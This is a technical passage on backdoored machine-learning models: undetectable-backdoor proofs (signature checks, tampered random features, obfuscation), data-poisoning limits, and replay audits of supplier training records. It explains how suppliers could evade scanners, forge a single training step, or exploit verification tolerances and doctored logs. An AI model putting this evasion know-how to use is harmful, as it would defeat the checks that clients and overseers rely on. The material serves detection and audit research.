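If half of the attackers use a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't detect, the detection rate falls to 44%, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is about 0.56%. If all of them do, that chance stays at 1%. A supplier that knows which scanner the client uses can choose such a backdoor, or run the scanner before delivery and keep changing the model until it passes. For some backdoors, there are proofs that no efficient search can find them.

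The result also applies only to the model as the client scanned it. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six defences, including Neural Cleanse and MNTD, on image models whose backdoor stays dormant until the client adapts them to a new task. Most of the models got past these defences. Help Net Security reports that, once adapted, the models gave the attacker's answer on close to 99% of triggered images. A client who adapts a model should therefore scan the adapted version too, although a scanner that works on ordinary backdoors may not work on this kind.

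The client should record which scanner it used, which behaviours it tested for, and whether it ran the scan before or after any fine-tuning or quantisation. A specific finding such as "No fixed-output trigger found in the quantised model" is useful later, but none of these scans can support a claim of "No backdoor".

### Reading a flagged scan

A flag is stronger evidence of a backdoor if the detector also finds the trigger. A detector such as MNTD gives only a verdict, so the client has to consider how common backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the detector catches 88% of those but also flags 1% of clean models, only about 8% of flagged models have a backdoor. The client would be wrong to accuse a supplier on that basis, but might reasonably pay for a closer look.

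When the scanner recovers a candidate trigger, the client can test it on prompts that weren't used in the search. A few dozen are enough to check a supposed success rate of nearly 100%. The client should then try the same string on other models from the same family. If it works on those too, it is probably a jailbreak. If it works only on the suspect model, and other random strings don't work on it, a planted trigger is much more likely.

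Even then, the supplier may not have meant any harm. The trigger could be a natural shortcut, or it could come from documents that a stranger planted on a website. Some developers also plant triggers on purpose as fingerprints, to recognise copies of their own models. The behaviour is better evidence than the trigger alone. A string that makes the model output a serial number fits the fingerprint explanation, but one that makes it insert security flaws into code does not. Whatever the explanation, the client can now show the supplier an input that reliably makes the model misbehave and ask how the model was trained.

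## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by inspection

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that there are backdoors that no efficient scanner can detect, unless certain problems that cryptographers believe to be hard turn out to be easy.

In the paper's version of the loan example, a company called Snoogle supplies the bank's classifier and plants a backdoor in it. Snoogle also sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them which minor details to change so that the classifier will approve them.

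### What "undetectable" means

Let Train be the honest algorithm that the bank asked for, and h the classifier it produces. A backdoor consists of two algorithms:

(h̃, bk) ← Backdoor(data)

x′ ← Activate(x; bk)

Snoogle runs Backdoor in place of Train and gets a classifier h̃ and a secret key bk. It delivers h̃ and keeps bk. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

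‖x − x′‖ ≤ r and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Here r limits the size of the change, and the answers are +1 (approve) and −1 (refuse). In BadNets the same sticker worked on every stop sign, but Activate can change each input differently, so there may be no fixed trigger to search for.

To define undetectability, imagine a referee who gives a detector A either an honest model h or a backdoored model h̃. The detector outputs 1 if it thinks the model has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector A,

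|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

The number n is a security parameter, like the length of a cryptographic key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. Cryptographers call backdoored and honest models computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient scanner, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate differ by at most negl(n). A scanner that flagged 88% of these backdoored models would also flag about 88% of honest ones.

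A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient detector can find it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if none can find it even with access to the model's weights and architecture.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, which concerns people who have seen the backdoor in use. The definition compares two attackers, one who has the model and can ask for triggered versions of any inputs it likes, and another who has only the model. Each tries to produce a new pair of nearby inputs that the model answers oppositely. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first attacker succeeds hardly more often than the second. The comparison is needed because ordinary adversarial examples may let either attacker succeed sometimes. Non-replicability protects Snoogle's business because a customer can't work out how to clean anyone else's profile.

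### A backdoor that checks a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple checksum. Snoogle divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The trigger is present if the count of non-negative numbers in every group is odd or even according to that group's secret bit. For any given input, the chance that randomly chosen secret bits all match is 2⁻ⁿ. With 256 groups that is about 10⁻⁷⁷, so no feasible number of random tests will find a match. Snoogle can still add the trigger to any input by changing the sign of at most one number in each group, and it uses one further number to set the model's answer.

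Anyone who reads the weights can find the checksum's secret string, and anyone who knows the groups can recover it from a single triggered input.

A digital signature removes the second weakness. Snoogle can sign loan applications just as a publisher signs a model file, and build the public key pk into the model to check them. It treats each input as having three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The main content is w, the single bit y is the answer Snoogle wants, and σ is the space where a signature can go. The backdoored model is

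h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if Verify(pk, (w, y), σ) accepts

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, y) with its private key sk, and writes the signature into the space for σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is now the length of the signature.

Querying this model does not reveal the backdoor. The model gives the same answer as the honest model to every input that lacks a valid signature, and a tester without sk can't produce a valid signature except by forging one. Every test the bank can feasibly run, however it chooses the inputs, therefore returns the answers an honest model would give. This covers accuracy tests, audits by another model and trigger searches that use only outputs.

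The construction works with any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because each new triggered input needs a new signature. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the backdoor can survive further training.

Someone who reads the weights may still notice the signature checker. It runs alongside the original network and does arithmetic unrelated to loans, and a bank that specified the architecture might see the extra parts. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker in their main construction, but they show that a checker for signatures based on lattice problems fits into four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has four or more. They think such a network would look more natural,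 but they have no proof that a reader of the weights would miss the checker.

A bank that found the checker would have good evidence of tampering, since one has no obvious use in a loan model. But the weights contain only the public key, so the bank could not trigger the backdoor and would have no example of the model misbehaving to show Snoogle.

The input must also be large enough to hide the trigger. The proof assumes that the input has more bits than the signature, and Ed25519, a common type of signature, takes 512 bits. Snoogle could hardly hide that many in the last few digits of a loan amount. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and changing the lowest bit of each one would be invisible. An image classifier would therefore be an easier target for this attack than the loan model used to explain it.

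### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights. Suppose the bank specifies both the algorithm and the data, and Snoogle uses exactly those. The algorithm is Random Fourier Features, a method from 2007 that trains a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Each cosine is one feature of the input. The network computes ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in gᵢ and adding the results. The algorithm first draws the numbers in gᵢ from a standard normal distribution and bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training then sets only the weights wᵢ, which determine how much each feature counts. Finally, sgn turns the weighted sum of the features into +1 or −1.

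Snoogle picks a secret vector s and draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which every gᵢ satisfies

⟨gᵢ, s⟩ ≈ k + ½ for some whole number k

Adding s to an input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + s⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + (2k + 1)π) = −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The backdoor key is s, which Activate adds to the input. Every feature then changes sign, so the total does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. This works for any weights wᵢ that training produces, as long as the total for x is not so close to zero that small errors matter.

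The bank could find the backdoor if it could tell that the gᵢ are not ordinary random vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is as hard as a known problem, Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Someone receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a standard normal vector and

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1), with e drawn from N(0, β²)

Here u is a secret direction, e is a little noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. Each z is a noisy measurement of how far y lies along u, reduced mod 1. The multiplier γ is large, at least 2√d for vectors of d numbers, so the measurement wraps around many times, which removes nearly all the useful information. The task is to tell these pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1.

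Snoogle gets its vectors by keeping only values of y for which z is close to ½, with s = γu. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the secret direction, so researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". A further step makes s nonzero at only a small share of the input's positions, so Snoogle has to change only a few of the input's numbers.

The hardness assumption concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve both of two standard problems: estimating the length of the shortest vector in any given lattice, and finding a full set of nearly shortest vectors. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. Anyone with a working detector for Snoogle's backdoor could break the assumption by training a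 network with vectors of unknown origin and using the detector to tell whether the vectors came from the pancakes.

The backdoor stays hidden even if the client also has the training data and the random numbers. Rerunning the full training with the supplier's numbers would reproduce the delivered model exactly, including the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the client can provide the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest.

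The first remedy takes little work here. If the bank chooses the starting value for a standard random-number generator, it can regenerate the gᵢ and compare them with those in the delivered model. In an ordinary deep network, training overwrites the starting weights, so the client would also need a trustworthy record of how training began.

This backdoor is easy to copy. A customer who has both an original application and its cleaned version can subtract one from the other to get s, then use s to clean anyone's profile.

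Researchers also disagree about how much the key helps an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that natural adversarial examples need changes of about √d, where d is the number of values in the input, whereas their backdoor needs changes of only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. For an input of 10,000 values and an ε of ¼, that is roughly 10 instead of 100. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out deliberate attacks made without the key. They report that such attacks can efficiently outperform the key holder, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. If they are right, the backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives Snoogle little that an outsider couldn't get.

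Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU features, which have the form max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩). Snoogle draws the gᵢ with slightly more variance along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the features and pushes the output across the decision threshold. To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to solve a version of sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem, the problem of detecting whether someone has hidden a fully connected group of points in a large random network.

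These proofs also limit attempts to certify that a model resists adversarial examples. Suppose a training method guaranteed complete resistance. A supplier with an undetectable backdoor for that method could deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell that model from a resistant one.

Both white-box proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer of fixed random features. The 2022 proofs do not apply to the usual training of deep networks and language models, which adjusts every layer by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights could survive ordinary training.

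### Extensions to deep networks

In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that holds under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into a smaller set of m numbers. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

The supplier picks a secret vector z of +1s and −1s, and draws each row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to any input then barely changes the output. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, nobody without z can efficiently find two different inputs with such similar outputs. The supplier does the rest of the training honestly.

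This backdoor is hidden in a stronger sense, because even a detector with unlimited computing power can do barely better than guess. An honest random matrix also has vectors like z, so finding one does not prove that the model has a backdoor. The supplier's only advantage is already knowing such a vector. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible detector has a distinguishing advantage of about √(m/n), which is about 0.1 if the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. A detector deciding between an honest and a backdoored model, each equally likely, would then be right about 55% of the time.

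Unlike Snoogle, the supplier here can use the backdoor only to keep the output nearly the same when the input changes, not to choose a new answer. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that an attacker could use this to create false positives and false negatives. They also suggest a benign use, in which a developer reveals z to prove that it trained the model.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an image classifier that someone has already trained honestly. They change only its last, fully connected layers. Each column of weights w that they alter becomes

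w̃ = w + η + ξs

where η is random noise spread over the whole column, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random strength. An optimised trigger in the image produces a signal along s, which the altered layers pass on until it reaches the attacker's chosen category. Under the sparse PCA assumption, no efficient detector can reliably tell w + η + ξs from w + η.

This proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the clean one, because nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights. Choudhary and colleagues justify the comparison by showing that, under certain conditions, the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original. A sound detector must therefore accept the noisy copy as clean, so it can't reliably reject the backdoored model.

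A client could reject any model that seems to have random noise added to its finished weights, since honest suppliers rarely add it. The proof does not establish that this noise is hard to notice. A client who can get the original model can also subtract its weights from the supplied model's and see which columns changed.

The experiments covered three architectures and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6%. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, so they would be right about 56% of the time if half the models they tested had backdoors.

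But clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. If the noisy clean copy gives the same answers as the original, as the proof requires, a drop of several points would distinguish the backdoored model from that copy. This doesn't contradict the proof, which describes what happens as the layers grow without limit, but it suggests that the guarantee may not yet hold at the sizes tested.

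Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, also criticise this choice of comparison, because training would not naturally produce the noisy copy. They instead amplify a direction that the network has already learned. Any network that can tell two categories apart must represent the difference somehow, and a simple classifier trained on the network's activations can find the direction that separates them. They strengthen the network's response along that direction, then optimise a change to the image that pushes it from one category towards the other. The weight change ends up in the output layer, and the architecture stays the same.

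Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that this backdoor is undetectable. A detector would have to distinguish between two distributions of trained weights, and no one can write down either distribution. That makes it difficult to prove either that the backdoor can be detected or that it can't. In their tests on two common types of image network, Neural Cleanse and four other defences failed to neutralise the backdoor without making the model unusable.

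### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers networks of any depth, trained by any method. But the supplier must obfuscate the finished model, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. A supplier might have honest reasons for this, such as protecting its methods or the privacy of its training data.

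The proofs rely on a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The supplier converts the network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, the supplier can add a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

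Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation, but thought its guarantees were too weak to hide a backdoor among naturally trained models. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. Obfuscation alone then gives a client no reason to suspect a backdoor. But if honest suppliers don't obfuscate their models, a client can refuse any model that is obfuscated.

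For language models, the attacker also needs somewhere to put the trigger, because a sentence has no equivalent of a number's low-order digits, which can change unnoticed. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues agree that the constructions are far from practical, because known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are too inefficient.

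Draguns and colleagues (2024) built backdoors in transformers, the type of network used in current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, the method compiles cryptographic functions into the model's weights, so that no efficient attacker can trigger the backdoor without the secret, even with full access to the model. The construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability, so a client might notice that the weights contain something strange and still be unable to find out what it does.

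### Limits on what poisoned data can hide

These suppliers all control the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less power.

Let V(x) equal 1 if x should trigger the backdoor and 0 if it should not. The attacker gives the training procedure a set S of examples labelled according to V, and the model has to learn the rule from them. Kaneko points out that the attack is then itself a method for learning V:

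h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Here B is the rule that determines whether x triggers the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn B about as accurately as the attacker's backdoor does. If B is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, as a cryptographic rule would be, the poisoned model can't learn it either and the attack fails.

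Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger depended on a secret key simple enough to learn, and the attacker's success rose together with the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule. In another, the key made the rule as hard to learn as a problem related to Learning With Errors, and both the attacker and the defender stayed at chance.

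The result is most relevant to attacks by strangers who plant poisoned documents on websites, because they usually control nothing else. Its practical use to a client is limited, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a client who has just received a model has no confirmed triggers. The defender may also have to repeat the attacker's training, which is practical for a small fine-tune but not for a model trained from scratch. Kaneko's result also concerns only reconstructing the rule, so it does not guarantee that a client can detect a backdoor.

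*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a related theoretical paper, studies attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against them is as hard as learning the kind of function the model computes. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning for some kinds of function, but impossible for those complex enough to support obfuscation.

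### Whether the risk must be assumed

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the risk of a backdoor "must be assumed" whenever someone uses a classifier from an untrusted party. In practice, however, known attackers use weaker methods that leave detectable traces. Paxton-Fear and Mada, for instance, planted backdoors in open models by ordinary fine-tuning, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors that Microsoft researchers had trained in the same way.

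Goldwasser and colleagues have the stronger case when the client has only black-box access. A supplier that runs the model on its own machines doesn't need to build the signature checker into the network. It can check signatures with a few lines of ordinary software in front of the model, and the client's queries won't reveal the check. Any competent programmer could do this today.

The reply is stronger when the client has the weights. Each proof that covers this case depends on a condition the client might be able to refuse.

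| Construction | Models it covers | Condition the client could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier or ReLU features | One hidden layer of fixed random features | Random numbers chosen by the supplier |
| Secret vector in the first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two further restrictions | Random numbers chosen by the supplier |
| Noise and a sparse signal in the last layers | Trained image classifiers | Added noise, if the client can detect it |
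| Obfuscated network | Any network after obfuscation | An obfuscated model |

None of these proofs covers an ordinary language model that a supplier trained by gradient descent and delivered without obfuscation. Such a model could still contain a backdoor that no scanner can find. Goldwasser and colleagues think it plausible that some of the backdoors Hong, Carlini and Kurakin made by editing weights already meet the formal definition of undetectability, but nobody has proved it. An attacker can also succeed without such a proof if the backdoor gets past the detectors the client uses.

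Goldwasser et al. and Choudhary et al. both conclude that researchers should look for ways to disable a backdoor without having to find it first. The proofs also don't rule out checks that use more than the finished model. If a client specified the data, the algorithm and the random numbers, none of these constructions makes it impossible to check whether the supplier's computation followed them.

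## Recomputing parts of the training to check the supplier's record

The bank can check the firm's computation without repeating all of it by having the firm keep a record of the training and then recomputing, or replaying, a few randomly chosen parts of the training.

### How a replay audit works

Training is a chain of steps. Write Sᵢ for the complete state of the training after step i, and xᵢ for the batch of examples that step i used. Then

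Sᵢ = T(Sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

where T is the agreed rule for updating the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, stress that the state has to include more than the weights. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, usually keeps running averages of past gradients. The random-number generator has a state too, and the program tracks its place in the dataset and in the schedule of step sizes. A client who restored only the weights would get a different next step even from an honest record.

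Before training, the client and the supplier agree on the data, the settings, the starting weights and the random seed, and hash them all. The client should choose the seed, or draw it jointly with the supplier, because a supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers.

During training, the supplier computes a commitment for every step. In simplified form it is

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(Sᵢ₋₁), H(xᵢ), H(Sᵢ))

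where H is a hash function. The supplier sends the commitments to the client and saves a complete checkpoint at regular intervals. Each commitment includes the one before it, so changing any step afterwards would change every later commitment. The last one covers the final weights, and the client checks that the delivered model matches it, to rule out edits made after training.

The client chooses which steps to replay only after that, because a supplier who knew the choice in advance could compute just those steps honestly. The supplier then hands over the checkpoint and the batches, and the client checks their hashes, runs the steps and compares the result with the record. If the two sides might later dispute the choice, they can derive it from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule.

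*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a client can check training using hashes computed by the supplier. Each replay starts from a state the client hasn't checked, but that state is also the end of an earlier stretch of training, which the client could have chosen to replay instead. These stretches lead back to the starting weights and the data, which the client can check for itself, so only a record of the agreed training would pass every possible replay.

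### The chance of catching a forgery

Suppose the training has N steps, the supplier forged k of them, and the client replays s steps chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one forged step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s) ≈ 1 − (1 − s/N)ᵏ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 100 forged steps out of 10,000 and 300 replayed, this is about 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%, for 3% of the original computation. With one forged step the chance is only 3%. To catch a single forged step 95% of the time, the client would have to replay 95% of the training.

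These figures assume a checkpoint at every step, which is rarely practical. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculate that a million-step run that trains only 25 million weights would need 90.6 tebibytes of storage. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps reduces that to 46.5 gibibytes.

Replaying scattered steps is wasteful when checkpoints are sparse. If the supplier saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the client has to run about 50 steps to check a random step, so 300 separate checks would take more computation than the whole 10,000-step training. It is better to replay three of the 100 intervals in full, which is again 3% of the work. But the chance of catching a forgery then depends on how many intervals contain one. Any replay would catch a forgery if the supplier put one forged step in each interval, but the chance is 3% if all 100 forged steps are in the same interval. Jin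 and colleagues therefore expect a well-informed attacker to tamper with as few parts of the record as possible.

### How few steps a backdoor needs

In principle, a supplier could insert a backdoor by forging a single step in the record. It could prepare a backdoored model separately, train the ordered model honestly up to some step, and then record a jump from the honest weights to the backdoored ones. As Xia and colleagues point out, every later step can be computed correctly from the altered weights, so only a replay that includes the jump will fail. The supplier could record a direct edit to a few neurons in the same way. Jin and colleagues found that tampering confined to one step is the hardest kind to catch.

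A client can make this harder by always replaying the final interval, where an edit to the finished weights would naturally go, as well as a random selection of others. If the supplier makes the edit earlier, the honest training that follows may weaken the backdoor, though Souly and colleagues found that this happens slowly. The client can also compare neighbouring checkpoints for unusually large changes. To avoid this, the supplier would have to spread the edit over more steps, which gives random replays more chances to find it.

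Secretly added training data usually affects more steps. Jin and colleagues consider a published attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples. At 16 examples per step, these fill at least 22 four-step blocks. Checking the data in a random tenth of the blocks would catch the attack about 90% of the time. If a supplier slipped 250 poisoned documents into 250 different steps, replaying 3% of the steps would have a more than 99.9% chance of catching at least one. But this works only if the documents are not in the agreed dataset.

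None of these studies measured the smallest number of forged steps that can plant a working backdoor. Until someone does, a client who replays 3% of the training should assume that a determined supplier has up to a 97% chance of planting one undetected.

A penalty can make up for some of this. Su and colleagues have the supplier put down a deposit, which it loses if a replay fails. Let p be the chance of catching a cheat, η the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, R the fee, L the penalty, C the training cost that cheating saves, and V the cheat's private value to the supplier. Honesty pays better when

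(p − η)(R + L) > C + (1 − p)V

This works well against a supplier who only wants to save money. In the paper's example, auditing 5% of the run requires a deposit of about $493. Suppose instead that a backdoor in the bank's loan model is worth $1 million and the chance of catching it is 3%. Ignoring false rejections and saved costs, the fee and penalty together would have to exceed 0.97 × 1,000,000 / 0.03, or about $32 million, to deter the supplier.

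### Choosing where to look

Training software normally logs the loss and the size of each weight update, and a client could look for unusual values to find suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues put the 15% of steps with the most unusual values in a priority group and used most of the replays on that group. They tested this on six real fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with 200 steps, five of them tampered with.

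When the supplier multiplied the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) by four, three of the five bad steps were in the priority group in every run. The client needed 19 samples for a 90% chance of picking a bad step, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. Skipped updates stood out much less. In two of the three runs, none were in the priority group, and the client needed 92 samples.

The supplier writes the log, so it can make the bad steps look normal. When the researchers smoothed the reported values, the sample size rose to 92 for the other attack as well. They also calculated all these sample sizes knowing which steps were bad, which a real client would not know. A sensible client would therefore keep a full set of uniformly random checks and use the log to direct some extra ones.

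### Honest error and the room it leaves

Even when nobody cheats, a replay may not reproduce the recorded weights exactly. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces that it adds in parallel, and different chips and software split them differently. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences can accumulate.

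The obvious remedy is to accept small differences. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues took this approach in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), an early and influential replay scheme. The trainer saved intermediate weights, data order and settings. The verifier recomputed selected stretches, giving priority to the largest weight updates, and accepted a stretch if the distance between its own weights W′ and the recorded weights W was small enough:

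‖W′ − W‖ ≤ τ

The threshold τ had to be large enough to allow for hardware differences in honest training. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 critique co-written by several of the same researchers, describes how a dishonest supplier can exploit this allowance, which is the main problem for a client. The supplier can push the weights in a chosen direction by slightly less than τ in every stretch, and over a long run these pushes add up. Because the verifier checks the stretches with the largest updates, the supplier can also keep its forged updates small to avoid having them checked.

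Su and colleagues measured how much room such a threshold leaves. They had a supplier add a small, targeted push to each gradient:

G′ = G + λ · G_target

Here G is the honest gradient, G_target pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer, and λ is as large as the check allows. The attack targeted 100 answers the model had got right by a narrow margin. The table gives the share of answers the attack changed despite a Proof-of-Learning-style distance check.

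| Model | Replay of 1 step | Replay of 10 steps | Replay of 100 steps | Replay of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (language) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Longer replays need a looser threshold, so storing fewer checkpoints weakens the check. Su and colleagues also tried the attack on a version of Jia and colleagues' method, which sends stretches of training to several cloud companies. With six honest servers and one attacker, the attack changed 64% of the answers. These tests come from the developers of a competing method, who rebuilt the older checks in simplified form. The attacks they tested changed individual answers and did not plant a triggered backdoor.

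Su and colleagues' own system, OVIG, still tolerates honest error but measures it in more detail. At the end of a replay, it computes one gradient from the recorded weights and another from the recomputed weights, using the same batch. It then compares the two gradients across millions of numbers, or a random sample of them, and limits the difference at each of a range of percentiles. A change concentrated in a few weights can stand out at the top percentiles even if it barely affects the overall distance. To set the limits, the researchers ran honest training on ten types of GPU and tripled the largest differences they saw. With these limits, the targeted attack changed no answers, even with 2,000-step replays.

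The limits have to suit the training job being checked. Su and colleagues set limits on a mathematics dataset, applied them to another dataset, and wrongly rejected 1.1% of honestly trained intervals. If that rate held and the errors were independent, an audit of 25 intervals would wrongly reject an honest supplier about 24% of the time.

The alternative is to remove the differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* does this by recording rounding decisions, but Su and colleagues estimate that it needs over 1,100 times as much storage as OVIG. Xia and colleagues instead require the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software, set to perform operations in a fixed order. They replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and reproduced every one to the last bit. Any difference then counts as a failure, so the supplier has no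 allowance to exploit. However, their method slows training and requires the auditor to find matching hardware.

### Who does the replaying

A client may not have enough GPU memory to replay even one training step of a large model. In Xia and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model took 64 gibibytes of GPU memory, although the supplier was training only a small adapter. To use their system, ReplayAudit (November 2026), the client or an auditor it appoints needs a machine with that much memory. The supplier must also let the auditor see the checkpoints and batches.

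In OVIG (June 2026), each member of a committee replays the chosen training intervals and votes. The client has to trust that most members are honest. The supplier posts its commitments on a blockchain, and the committee needs access to the training data.

AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues, March 2026) is for suppliers who keep the weights secret. It replays parts of the training on the supplier's own servers, inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the supplier is assumed to be unable to tamper with. Enclaves have too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps each. The supplier also records the values that pass between neighbouring blocks, so the enclave can replay one block without loading the others.

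That takes a lot of storage. For 2,048 training examples, the two language models needed between 131 and 304 gigabytes. At the same rate, 100,000 examples would need roughly 6 to 15 terabytes. The checks are also slow because they run on ordinary processors. Checking a fifth of the blocks of the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes of enclave time for a training run that lasted 76 seconds, though several enclaves can share the work.

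*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which the supplier's machines repeat some training steps during the training itself. An accompanying program selects about 1% of steps at random, making each selection only after the step has run. The client receives a signed certificate, which it can check on a single processor core without training anything.

Liu and Sharma's program fingerprints the weights at every step, because storing them all would be too slow. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrower matrix Q and hashes the result θQ. A supplier could look for a change Δ that the fingerprint misses, one with ΔQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change almost certainly cannot be confined to a few weights. When the program repeats a step, it also compares one weight picked at random, which is more likely to be a changed weight if many were changed.

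The weak point is that the program runs on a machine the supplier controls. Its code is obfuscated to protect the signing keys, and Liu and Sharma assume that the supplier cannot extract the keys, alter the program or imitate it. They call this an engineering assumption, and their formal proof relies on a slower cryptographic method instead. Of the four systems, this one requires the least from the client but the most trust in software on the supplier's side.

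### Checking that data were not used

A client may want to know whether particular data were left out, for example its own test questions or a document it knows to be poisoned. For this purpose, Liu and Sharma's certificate includes a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in the training text:

h = (d₁aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L) mod p

Here d₁ to d_L are the tokens, written as numbers, and a and p are fixed. Moving along by one token takes only a small update, so the program can hash the whole text quickly. The client hashes its own document in the same way and looks for matches. If it finds none, and the certificate covers all the training, the supplier did not train on that text.

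An earlier approach tests how well a model has memorized recent training examples. It can suggest that the supplier used the declared data, but it did not reliably detect extra data in Liu and Sharma's experiments. The new method is more useful for detecting extra data, but it matches exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrased test question. It also depends on the random replays to catch a supplier who trained on undeclared data. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the amounts of data that known poisoning attacks use, but they spread the changes evenly through the training. Replaying 1% of steps gives about a 95% chance of detection if the supplier altered 300 steps, but a 1% chance if it altered only one.

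### What the systems cost and which forgeries they caught

| System | Largest model tested | Added cost | Forgeries tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | 11–36% more training time for the language models, plus the enclave checks | Two backdoors made by editing weights; small changes designed to fit within the tolerance |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion | 14.3% more computation, including an audit of 5% of the run | Dropped examples, outdated gradients, lower precision, altered inputs, targeted pushes |
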